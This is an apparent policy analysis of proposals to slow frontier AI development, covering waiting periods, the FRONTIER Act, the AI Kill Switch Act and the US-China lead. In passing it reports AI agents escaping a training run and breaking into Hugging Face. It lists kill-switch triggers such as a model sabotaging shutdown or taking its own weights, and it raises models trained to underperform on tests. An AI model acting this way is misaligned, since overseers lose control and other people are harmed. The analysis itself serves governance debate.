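The September pause is the strongest evidence that voluntary slowing can replace regulation. OpenAI paused training within days of the escape at the latest, probably sooner than any court would have ordered it to. It would probably have done so even without SB 53, since agents that escape from a training run also endanger the company running it.

In other cases, governments were more involved than the word "voluntary" implies. A British state institute ran one of the tests that led Anthropic to pause. By the time Astra approached the critical level, SB 53 already required OpenAI to follow its own framework. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August, it "voluntarily informed the administration", according to a White House official quoted by Axios. Less than two months earlier, the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's models offline. These facts don't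 show that officials caused a pause, but they do mean that nobody has seen how these companies would behave without a regulator.

Regulation, or the prospect of it, probably affects the longer and more expensive delays most. A company has its own reasons to fix an obvious flaw, but much less reason to hold back a model that seems sound for months while rivals catch up. In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar request in his November essay. Anthropic can wait six weeks by itself, but he wants a law that would make its competitors wait as well.

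## Proposed limits on the speed of development

Anthropic argued in February that a developer achieves little by slowing down alone. A law that slowed every frontier developer at once would address that concern. Amodei outlined a law to limit the pace of development in his essay of 30 November, and OpenAI's leaders suggested a different limit the same day. Two bills in the House of Representatives would let federal officials stop a model in an emergency. None of these proposals is in force.

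### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants the law to cover only companies at or near the frontier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would:

1. require developers to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as at release, and to report serious incidents;
2. require government agencies or licensed outsiders to test models, and let regulators block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk;
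3. require developers to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access close to that of an employee;
4. make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work;
5. let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The first principle would steer development. It goes further than the state laws by requiring an assessment when training starts. But an inspector would mostly see a document, and a developer can write a good one without changing its practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and he thinks Anthropic could game one too.

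The second principle could affect any kind of pace, depending on how the law defined an unacceptable risk. Inspectors would have test results, which are better evidence than a company's own description. But a developer could evade a block by training its model to do badly on the tests. This possibility made Leicht wary of laws tied to test scores.

### The waiting period, worked through

The waiting period is the most specific of the five proposals. It would delay a new model's use in developing its successor, giving people time to study the model first. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The delay would directly slow internal use, but its effect on the pace of capability gains depends on how much the new model would have helped.

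Suppose a developer produces a new generation every T months, and each new model lets researchers work u times as fast as its predecessor did. With the old model, the next generation would take them uT months. If they have to use the old model for the first w months, they still have uT − w months of work left at the old speed, which the new model lets them finish in T − w/u months. The whole generation therefore takes

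w + T − w/u = T + w(1 − 1/u) months.

With T = 4, w = 3 and u = 1.3, a generation takes about 4.7 months instead of 4, or 17% longer. With u = 2, it takes 5.5 months, or 38% longer. The table shows how much longer a four-month generation takes under different waits.

| Speed-up from the new model (u) | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3% | 12% | 17% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% | 38% |
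| 4 | 9% | 38% | 56% |

Under a rule it set for itself, Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on the capabilities of future ones. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, concedes that this is short but thinks it "enough to prevent the tightest version of the RSI [recursive self-improvement] loop" (quoted in Reece, *Today's AI safety posts*, 2026). During that time, Anthropic can still use the model for security and safety research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026).

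If each generation brought the same gain as before, a 90-day wait would reduce Epoch's 15 points a year to about 12.8 at u = 1.3 and 10.9 at u = 2. Anthropic's 14 days would reduce it to 14.6 at u = 1.3. The 2.2-point loss from a 90-day wait at u = 1.3 is smaller than the gap that one postponed flagship can open in the index, so even a waiting period that worked as intended might not show up in the figures for its first year.

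The wait delays a developer more as its models become more useful for research, which is presumably intended. But the delay to each generation can't exceed the wait, however large u becomes. The formula stops working when w is longer than uT, because researchers would then use the old model to finish the next one before the wait ended. If generations took two months and u were 1.3, the formula would fail for any wait longer than 2.6 months.

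Nobody has a reliable figure for u. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier can't be used for u, because more chips and staff would also have contributed. The calculation also leaves out scheduling. Suppose u is 2, and two of the four months go to a training run that takes equally long whichever model the researchers use. If the developer does the run during the 90-day wait, it loses half a month instead of 1.5 months. It might also develop successive models at overlapping times, so that some researchers always have work that doesn't need the newest model.

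An inspector would compare the date when training ended with logs of which model each research team used. That is easier to check than whether a model is safe, but only someone with access to the logs can do it. A developer would still have several ways around the rule:

- It could use a half-trained version in research, if the law, like Anthropic's rule, started the clock at the end of training.
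- It could train a small model on the new model's answers and use the small one.
- It could present capability research as safety research. A tool that catches errors in code written by AI serves both purposes.
- It could make one large improvement in several steps, none of which produced a "much more capable" model.
- It could use a rival's newly released model while its own was waiting, unless the law covered that as well.

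A legislature could close the first and last of these fairly easily. The safety exemption is harder to close, because removing it would keep developers from using their best tools to find problems in a new model.

### Evaluators with a legal right to be there

Embedded evaluators would make developers more likely to be caught if they broke another rule, such as the waiting period, but would not slow anyone down by themselves. They would examine training processes as well as finished models, and report incidents. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei said in September that such evaluators "can check at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

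Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such access voluntarily. Ben Lorica, a technology writer who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, says in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) that METR's researchers already have employee-like access at Anthropic. Mowshowitz says that the companies give evaluators some access but withhold full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Both may be right, since "employee-like" access can be broad or narrow, and most employees of an AI company can't see everything either.

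A legal duty to give outside evaluators access would stop developers from deciding what evaluators can see. METR and Redwood Research had to accept OpenAI's limits when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI could have refused them access. An evaluator with a statutory right of access could ask to see the safeguards, and go to the regulator if the company refused. A developer could still keep its plans out of the systems that evaluators saw, or move some research to a contractor. The law would therefore have to cover affiliates and contractors, and protect employees who told evaluators what was missing.

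Amodei models his proposal on bank supervision. American regulators station examiners with legal powers at the largest banks, but the record of these public officials is mixed. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found in its own review that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Similarly, if an evaluator discovers that a developer is ignoring its waiting period, the discovery will have no effect unless an official acts on it.

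### Limits on what a model can do

Amodei's fifth principle could slow capability gains by letting regulators stop a developer from training a model past a threshold until its safety measures caught up. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds, which a qualified agency would set. He suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Congress has not formally authorised the centre. A House draft bill in June would have done so and given it $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

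OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a related proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", because people might be unable to control even a well-behaved system if nobody could understand it. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The main test at the first threshold would be monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Reece says Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how much smarter than people it should get.

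Altman and Brockman would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word (or piece of a word) the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N over a text of N pieces, then

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N).

A model that always gives the correct piece of text a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. The measure is precise, takes little computation, and doesn't depend on a limited supply of questions, as a test with right and wrong answers does.

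Perplexity would still be an awkward basis for a law. It depends on the text and on how a model divides words into pieces, so an inspector would need a standard unit and a secret text that no developer had trained on. It also measures prediction, whereas many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer. A developer could stop just short of a perplexity threshold and keep improving its model at research or hacking by those other means. Altman and Brockman would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, which would catch some of these improvements. They have also begun to publish the perplexity of OpenAI's own models over time.

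The proposed shared standards do not specify any number, agency or penalty. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea, and the details will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) came closer to a literal speed limit. It suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year.

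Any limit on capability is hard to apply before a model exists, because developers learn how capable a model is mostly by training it. Regulators who wait for test results after training can still forbid the model's use, but they then have to protect its weights from theft. Testing at intervals during training would help, provided the developer had to pause while someone examined the results.

### Counting computing power, or covering companies

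Officials could try to slow capability growth before a model exists by capping the computing power used to train it. Outsiders can see some of the evidence they would need to check compliance, since large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. OpenAI mentioned tracking both in a 2023 post. But the same chips also serve customers, so an inspector would need the operator's records to tell a training run from heavy customer use.

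A fixed cap on training compute would weaken over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given result every year, then after three years a training run at the cap would produce what had once required a run eight times as large. Regulators could lower the cap each year to compensate, but they would have to estimate how much methods had improved, and the companies have the best information about that. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps.

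How to count training compute is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should count compute twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. They also ask how to count compute for a model that keeps learning after release, and whether a rule should cover a small model if a larger one was used to discover its design. States could reasonably answer these questions differently, and a developer has a reason to argue for whichever answers keep it below the threshold.

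Some proposals would apply rules based on a company's characteristics, such as its total yearly spending on AI research or computing power, rather than those of individual models. In the United States this would cover five to ten firms. An inspector could begin with their accounts, which auditors already check. This approach determines only which companies a rule covers, so it would not affect the pace of development until a legislature added a requirement, such as a waiting period. That waiting period would apply to all of a company's models, including small ones that had learned from larger ones. A developer might respond by moving research into a separate firm, which is why such laws count affiliates together. A newcomer that had found a much cheaper way to train models would not be covered until its spending grew.

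### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, combines the two approaches by using computing power to define a frontier developer and money to decide how much that developer must do. The thresholds below come from the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and the duties come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

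| Tier | Threshold | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model at release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
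| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

Developers fall into the higher tiers only if they meet thresholds for both revenue and spending. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, spent it all on research and sold nothing would therefore need no framework, audit or verifier. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about the pace of development, since such a laboratory could devote all its resources to building a more capable model. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, even though better methods let developers build more capable models with less spending.

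Most of these duties would steer development. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that standard, a developer could argue that $900 billion in expected catastrophic harm was acceptable if the model's expected benefits were $1 trillion. The developer would also choose and pay its verifier. Lorica compares such arrangements to the credit-rating agencies, which gave top grades to bad mortgage securities issued by the banks that paid them. The bill partly guards against this, because a new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license verifiers and could revoke a licence if a verifier's methods failed.

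The bill would also close part of the reporting gap in California's law. Loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold.

One section would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, about 18% of the daily revenue of a developer earning $20 billion a year, and wilful violations would be crimes.

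This section is much closer to the emergency statute that the June export order lacked. The secretary would have to give reasons, state the conditions for lifting the order, and justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The section would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still use export controls if they gave another reason, such as access by foreign users.

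A developer could avoid an order as long as the danger looked serious but not yet imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that champions independent verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is close. The difference matters a lot for the pace of capability development, because the emergency power would stop one model in a crisis but would not limit how fast a developer could go if it never caused one.

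### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to be able to slow, restrict or shut down their own models. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Triggers might include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions or obtaining its own weights. Unintended conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify, a much lower threshold than the state laws set for catastrophic risk.

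The AI Kill Switch Act mainly affects models already in use. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill covers systems that used more than $100 million of computing power in development, if the company offers them to outsiders and earns at least $500 million a year from them. Because a research prototype earns nothing, the bill might not cover the internal model that helped to break into Hugging Face, and a developer could avoid the bill by keeping a dangerous model in-house.

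Inspectors could check compliance by asking a company to show that it can cut a model's computing power or disable one of its abilities. Anadolu Agency mentions audits, operational data and site visits. But Anthropic took two models offline within hours in June without any such law, so for models on a company's own servers, the law would mostly add the government's authority to give the order.

Adam Thierer, who defends permissionless innovation, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a power immediately against a cyber intrusion. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days before anyone issued an order, which supports his point. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. Reason says the bill may be a knee-jerk reaction to the break-in, but the draft of the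 U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, the week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

Fines would be up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. The higher figure is more than a third of the average daily revenue of a developer that takes in $20 billion a year.

### Defining self-improvement in law

Some campaigners want to pause or ban recursive self-improvement. Lorica objects that they would have to define it first. He asks whether the term covers a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. Without a clear definition, he is not sure what a ban would prohibit.

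Amodei thinks no company should engage in full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. The idea is clear, but it would make a weak legal test, because a developer could have a model do nearly all the work and one engineer approve the results each day. A judge would then have to decide how much the engineer must understand for the approval to count as human involvement.

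The waiting period avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on how much of the work the model does. If a new model improves the training pipeline on day 20 of a 90-day wait, the developer has broken the rule, whether an engineer supervised every step or none. The old model could legally do the same work. A court would still have to interpret "much more capable" and "safety work", but tax and drug law rely on distinctions at least as fine. An agency can give examples of safety work and update them, and a test suite can set a minimum difference in capability.

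So Lorica's objection, though strong against a ban, is weaker against a delay. It is harder to answer his doubts about proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a model can help with internal research. He argues that members of the public don't have access to a laboratory's training systems and may never see what the model would do with them. Amodei's version doesn't require public release, but researchers will learn little from the 90 days unless someone uses them to test the model in conditions like those it will work in. Lorica considers a short delay to complete safety tests a reasonable compromise.

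### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that only companies with large legal teams could comply with such rules, so the incumbents would write them and "close the club behind them". He also complains that Amodei discusses AI alignment at length but never asks who would oversee the regulators.

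The companies have an interest in these proposals. OpenAI says shared standards are needed so that more cautious developers aren't at a competitive disadvantage. Each company is also proposing what it already does. Anthropic has its evaluators and its 14-day period, and OpenAI publishes its perplexity. If a law required every company to adopt one company's practices, that company would have to change the least.

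Amodei responds that smaller firms would be exempt. He also wants companies that comply with the regulations to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, so the law would not give incumbents immunity. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors make the same point about small firms. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin said the act covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

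An exemption protects a start-up only while it stays small, so the cost of crossing the threshold matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that compliance costs $20 million a year. A developer that has just reached the FRONTIER Act's second tier spends about $333 million a year on AI, so compliance would add 6%. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year, it would add 0.2%. There is little direct evidence on the real cost for frontier developers. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up a quality-management system for high-risk AI would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but the duties are different and much lighter than continuous outside assessment. Regulation may also favour large firms. When Europe's privacy law took effect, websites kept the biggest technology suppliers and dropped smaller ones.

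The capture argument fits some proposals better than others. Audits, licences and reports have fixed costs, which are hardest on the smallest companies covered. A waiting period sets developers back most when the new model would speed up research most. If it applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, it restrains whoever is ahead but not those catching up, so it would be a poor choice for an incumbent that wanted to shut out competitors.

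Le Pogam's complaint about officials applies more strongly to Amodei's outline than to the FRONTIER Act, which limits how long an emergency order can last and gives the developer a hearing. A regulator that could extend a waiting period indefinitely would need similar limits. Otherwise, an official who disliked one company could hold back its best model while its rivals caught up.

### Who could pass such a law

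Both House bills will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In an August interview, Lieu said he wanted his bill passed this year because AI agents were still hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow," told a conference in September that the FRONTIER Act might get a hearing in November, and that he could combine it with related bills for a floor vote in December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of those related bills had reached the House floor by then.

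Democrats will take control of Congress in January, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report on the Bulgarian site Actualno. They will then choose which bills get hearings. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, who has resisted calls to slow AI development, can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A limit on the speed of AI development therefore needs either Trump's consent or votes from many Republicans.

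Republicans have co-sponsored both House bills, so some federal oversight has support in both parties. But neither bill contains a waiting period or a limit on capability, and their Republican sponsors present oversight as compatible with rapid progress. Obernolte's office describes the FRONTIER Act as protecting the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Support for audits and emergency powers is therefore weak evidence of support for a law meant to slow development.

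Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, is the other obstacle. Its supporters want one national standard. FedScoop reports that Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, warned of falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Opponents fear that a weak federal law would replace stronger state ones and that Congress would then be slow to update it. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz would accept pre-emption on subjects such as deepfakes and content labels, but only in the narrowest form for frontier safety.

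The original FRONTIER Act would bar states only from imposing "new" duties on frontier safety. The summary from Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws. Democrats are about to control both chambers and, as Trahan's later outline suggests, may see little reason to give up those laws. Many Republicans and companies may be reluctant to accept a federal law that doesn't replace the state ones.

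The wording also affects whether states can regulate the pace of development directly. The FRONTIER Act's clause, as the summary describes it, would probably let California pass a waiting period, because a waiting period is not a rule about transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would not, because it would override state laws on how developers build models before deployment, including waiting periods. That ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it.

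## Whether rivals abroad would overtake

A common objection to limiting the pace of AI is that China would take the lead. MeriTalk reported that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC on 12 October 2026 that there was "no magical kill switch", because if America slowed down, its adversaries would keep advancing. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

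The argument has four premises:

1. Strict rules would slow American developers.
2. Chinese developers would not slow down with them.
3. The American lead is short enough to lose.
4. Losing it would be worse than the risks that the rules reduce.

Whether regulation would slow American developers depends on what it requires. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules impose too small a burden to matter, given America's roughly tenfold advantage in computing power. That is plausible for the existing state laws. But a law meant to slow development would do so if it were effective, so its supporters still have to address the concern that foreign rivals would overtake American developers.

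### The size of the lead

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

These figures measure the time since an American model first matched the best current Chinese model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time a follower would need to reach today's frontier, which is harder to estimate. The two can differ substantially. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, had lagged the best closed models by four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the index. At 15 points a year, a developer would need more than six months to gain 8 points. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months, or 7 points.

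Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models trail the frontier in hacking ability alone. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up. But AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns that open models may not match the big jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. In a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far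 behind the leading American models at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Epoch's estimate of four months and AISI's of four to seven are therefore compatible, but both may underestimate the overall lead. Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, he thinks Chinese developers may be training their models to do well on the public tests, perhaps without meaning to. But *How far behind are open models* points out that on secret tests, testers may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models do worse.

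If the leader is L months ahead, a rule cuts its pace by a fraction s, and the follower carries on as before, the lead lasts L/s months. A 90-day waiting period might cut the pace by about 15%, on the more cautious of the assumptions used earlier, and a seven-month lead would then last almost four years. It would last 14 months with a 50% cut and seven months with a complete halt. So even if China did not slow down, the lead would last for years under a mild limit but would not outlast a long pause. If the follower also slows, by a fraction f, the lead lasts L/(s − f) months, so the result depends heavily on whether the follower slows too.

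### Fast-following

Chinese developers stay close to the frontier partly by learning from the leaders' models, methods and published results. The best-known way to do this is distillation, or training on another model's answers. Toner (2026) told the Senate that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that Anthropic considered distillation. By September 2026, Anthropic's count of suspicious exchanges had reached nearly 200 million, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot, one of the accused companies, has denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation.

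Distillation can work very well on narrow skills. A small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Followers also save money by copying proven techniques or waiting for specialised training data to get cheaper, and some may steal secrets.

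In an analysis of 3 December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk asked what would happen to Chinese AI if American developers slowed down. It puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not fast-follow. The second figure rests mainly on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think-tank, which reasoned as follows:

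- The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad.
- Judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should give a lead of about 13 months.
- Experiments such as DeepSeek's suggest that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

Subtracting the 6.5 months for distillation from the 13 months for computing power leaves an American lead of 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch measured. The match gives the estimates some support, but ChinaTalk thinks that other kinds of fast-following also help Chinese developers. If they help much, the match is partly luck, because the advantage in computing power must be worth more than 13 months or distillation less than 6.5. ChinaTalk concedes that evidence on distillation is scarce and that estimates of its value vary widely.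 It also suspects that the true American lead is about two months longer than Epoch's figure, because Epoch dates models by their release and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months.

A Chinese developer might instead overtake by finding better methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes two other ways to make up for scarce chips, copying methods and distilling models, but only better methods could put a follower ahead. The other two mainly help it catch up. Epoch guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap in computing power several times smaller but does not close it. It sees little reason to expect a follower to overtake through better methods, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and have developed many of the most important recent methods, including reasoning models, but it does not rule out a breakthrough.

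ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to agree that copying has limits. He banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese press report paraphrased in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said distillation could at best keep closing the gap with the leader and would make it hard to pull ahead.

The claim that China would not slow down is therefore probably at least partly false. But American companies are now trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects people to find ways around them. The safeguards hide a model's reasoning better than its actions. When a model edits files or runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can record every step, so copying may remain easiest in programming, the skill most useful for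 AI research.

If the safeguards last, supporters of pacing can't count on both a longer American lead and full Chinese dependence on American models. Chinese developers will fall further behind for now, which gives America more room to slow down. But their later progress will depend less on American models, so an American slowdown will slow them less.

### What slowing down would do to the lead

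ChinaTalk considered two kinds of rule. The first limits research inputs, such as developers' computing power or their use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk expects America would lose a good part of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it.

IFP's figures show why the loss might be moderate. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if each doubling contributes equally to the 13-month lead, each is worth 3.25 months. If American developers gave up half their computing power, the lead from computing power would fall to 9.75 months. If distillation still recovered 6.5 months, 3.25 months of lead would remain. If they gave up three-quarters, no lead would remain, unless distillation recovered less as the gap narrowed, which it might. These calculations describe a single cut. A fixed cap would reduce the lead further every year, because China would keep adding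 chips.

The second kind of rule makes developers hold back finished models for safety testing. Suppose fast-following gives Chinese developers six months of progress. If American companies kept each new model in-house for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the true gap might hardly change or might even grow. But the public would see only the older American models. A Chinese model might match those for a while, and politicians might well mistake that for losing the race.

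The analysis depends on American companies keeping secrets. A model held back for six months is worth stealing because a thief would get its abilities before its release. The analysis also relies on past relationships between computing power and capability, which may not last if AI takes over more of the research. Epoch expects that using the best models for research could widen the gap between rich and poor developers, even with the same chips. Under a limit on automated research, American developers would lose some of that advantage, while a Chinese developer with no such limit could use its own models freely.

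### Chips

American export controls, unlike the other rules discussed so far, are meant to slow foreign developers, by keeping the most advanced AI chips out of China. Chinese companies have got around them by smuggling chips and by renting computing power in other countries. According to IFP's figures in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's supply of AI computing power, and smuggled chips another fifth. Losing both would leave China with about 55% of its current supply. At 3.25 months per doubling of computing power, that would add a little under three months to the American lead.

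On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting the rental of computing power in foreign data centres to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that anyone supplying chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already providing such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

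ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's total but provide a third of the computing power it can use to train its most advanced models, because rented chips sit in larger clusters. In its model, every 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule blocks delays China's frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Blocking 60% would therefore delay it by a bit more than six months. ChinaTalk expects the delay in capability to be smaller than this delay in getting chips.

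The rule's effect could also be much smaller if Chinese companies can get around it. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which video to show next. The largest operator of the data centres in question, in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, so a generous reading of the exemption could exclude much of the trade from the rule. The rule does not yet cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent computing power in Virginia. Middlemen can also hide the real customer. American officials are criminally investigating one such company, Megaspeed, which reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

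There are early signs that the restrictions matter. Z.ai missed its November target for its next flagship, and one source told Reuters that the rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Both accounts come from anonymous insiders, who also blamed the safeguards against distillation. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has since looked for computing power in Europe and started distilling models from Google and Meta.

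The controls may work less well in a few years. UBS, a bank, thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply almost 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. They could reach that share without matching Nvidia, though. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making a kind of memory that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, and only a fifth of its output is usable.

### Moving abroad

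Regulation could also push American developers to move to a country with laxer rules, though moving a frontier developer would be much harder than registering a company elsewhere.

A developer that moved its headquarters out of America would need data centres and chips. American data-centre capacity should reach 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Before the November rule on chip exports, analysts expected the big Chinese technology companies to lease nearly 4 gigawatts abroad by 2029. The rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the shipments. A developer could therefore build a data centre in Malaysia fairly easily as an American company, but would lose the exemption if it moved. The American government might also try to use export law to stop it from taking its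 model weights.

Researchers can move more easily than data centres, but they have tended to stay where the chips and salaries are. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 still did. This is only indirect evidence, because more might leave if their employer moved.

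Customers are the strongest tie developers have to the United States. Congress could follow the EU's approach and apply a speed limit to every developer that sells in the country, including its affiliates. A developer could then escape the limit only by giving up its American customers. If Congress limited only training on American soil, a developer could keep its headquarters and customers in the United States and do the restricted work in a foreign subsidiary. Relocation is therefore a weakness of badly drafted limits, and legislators can fix most of it.

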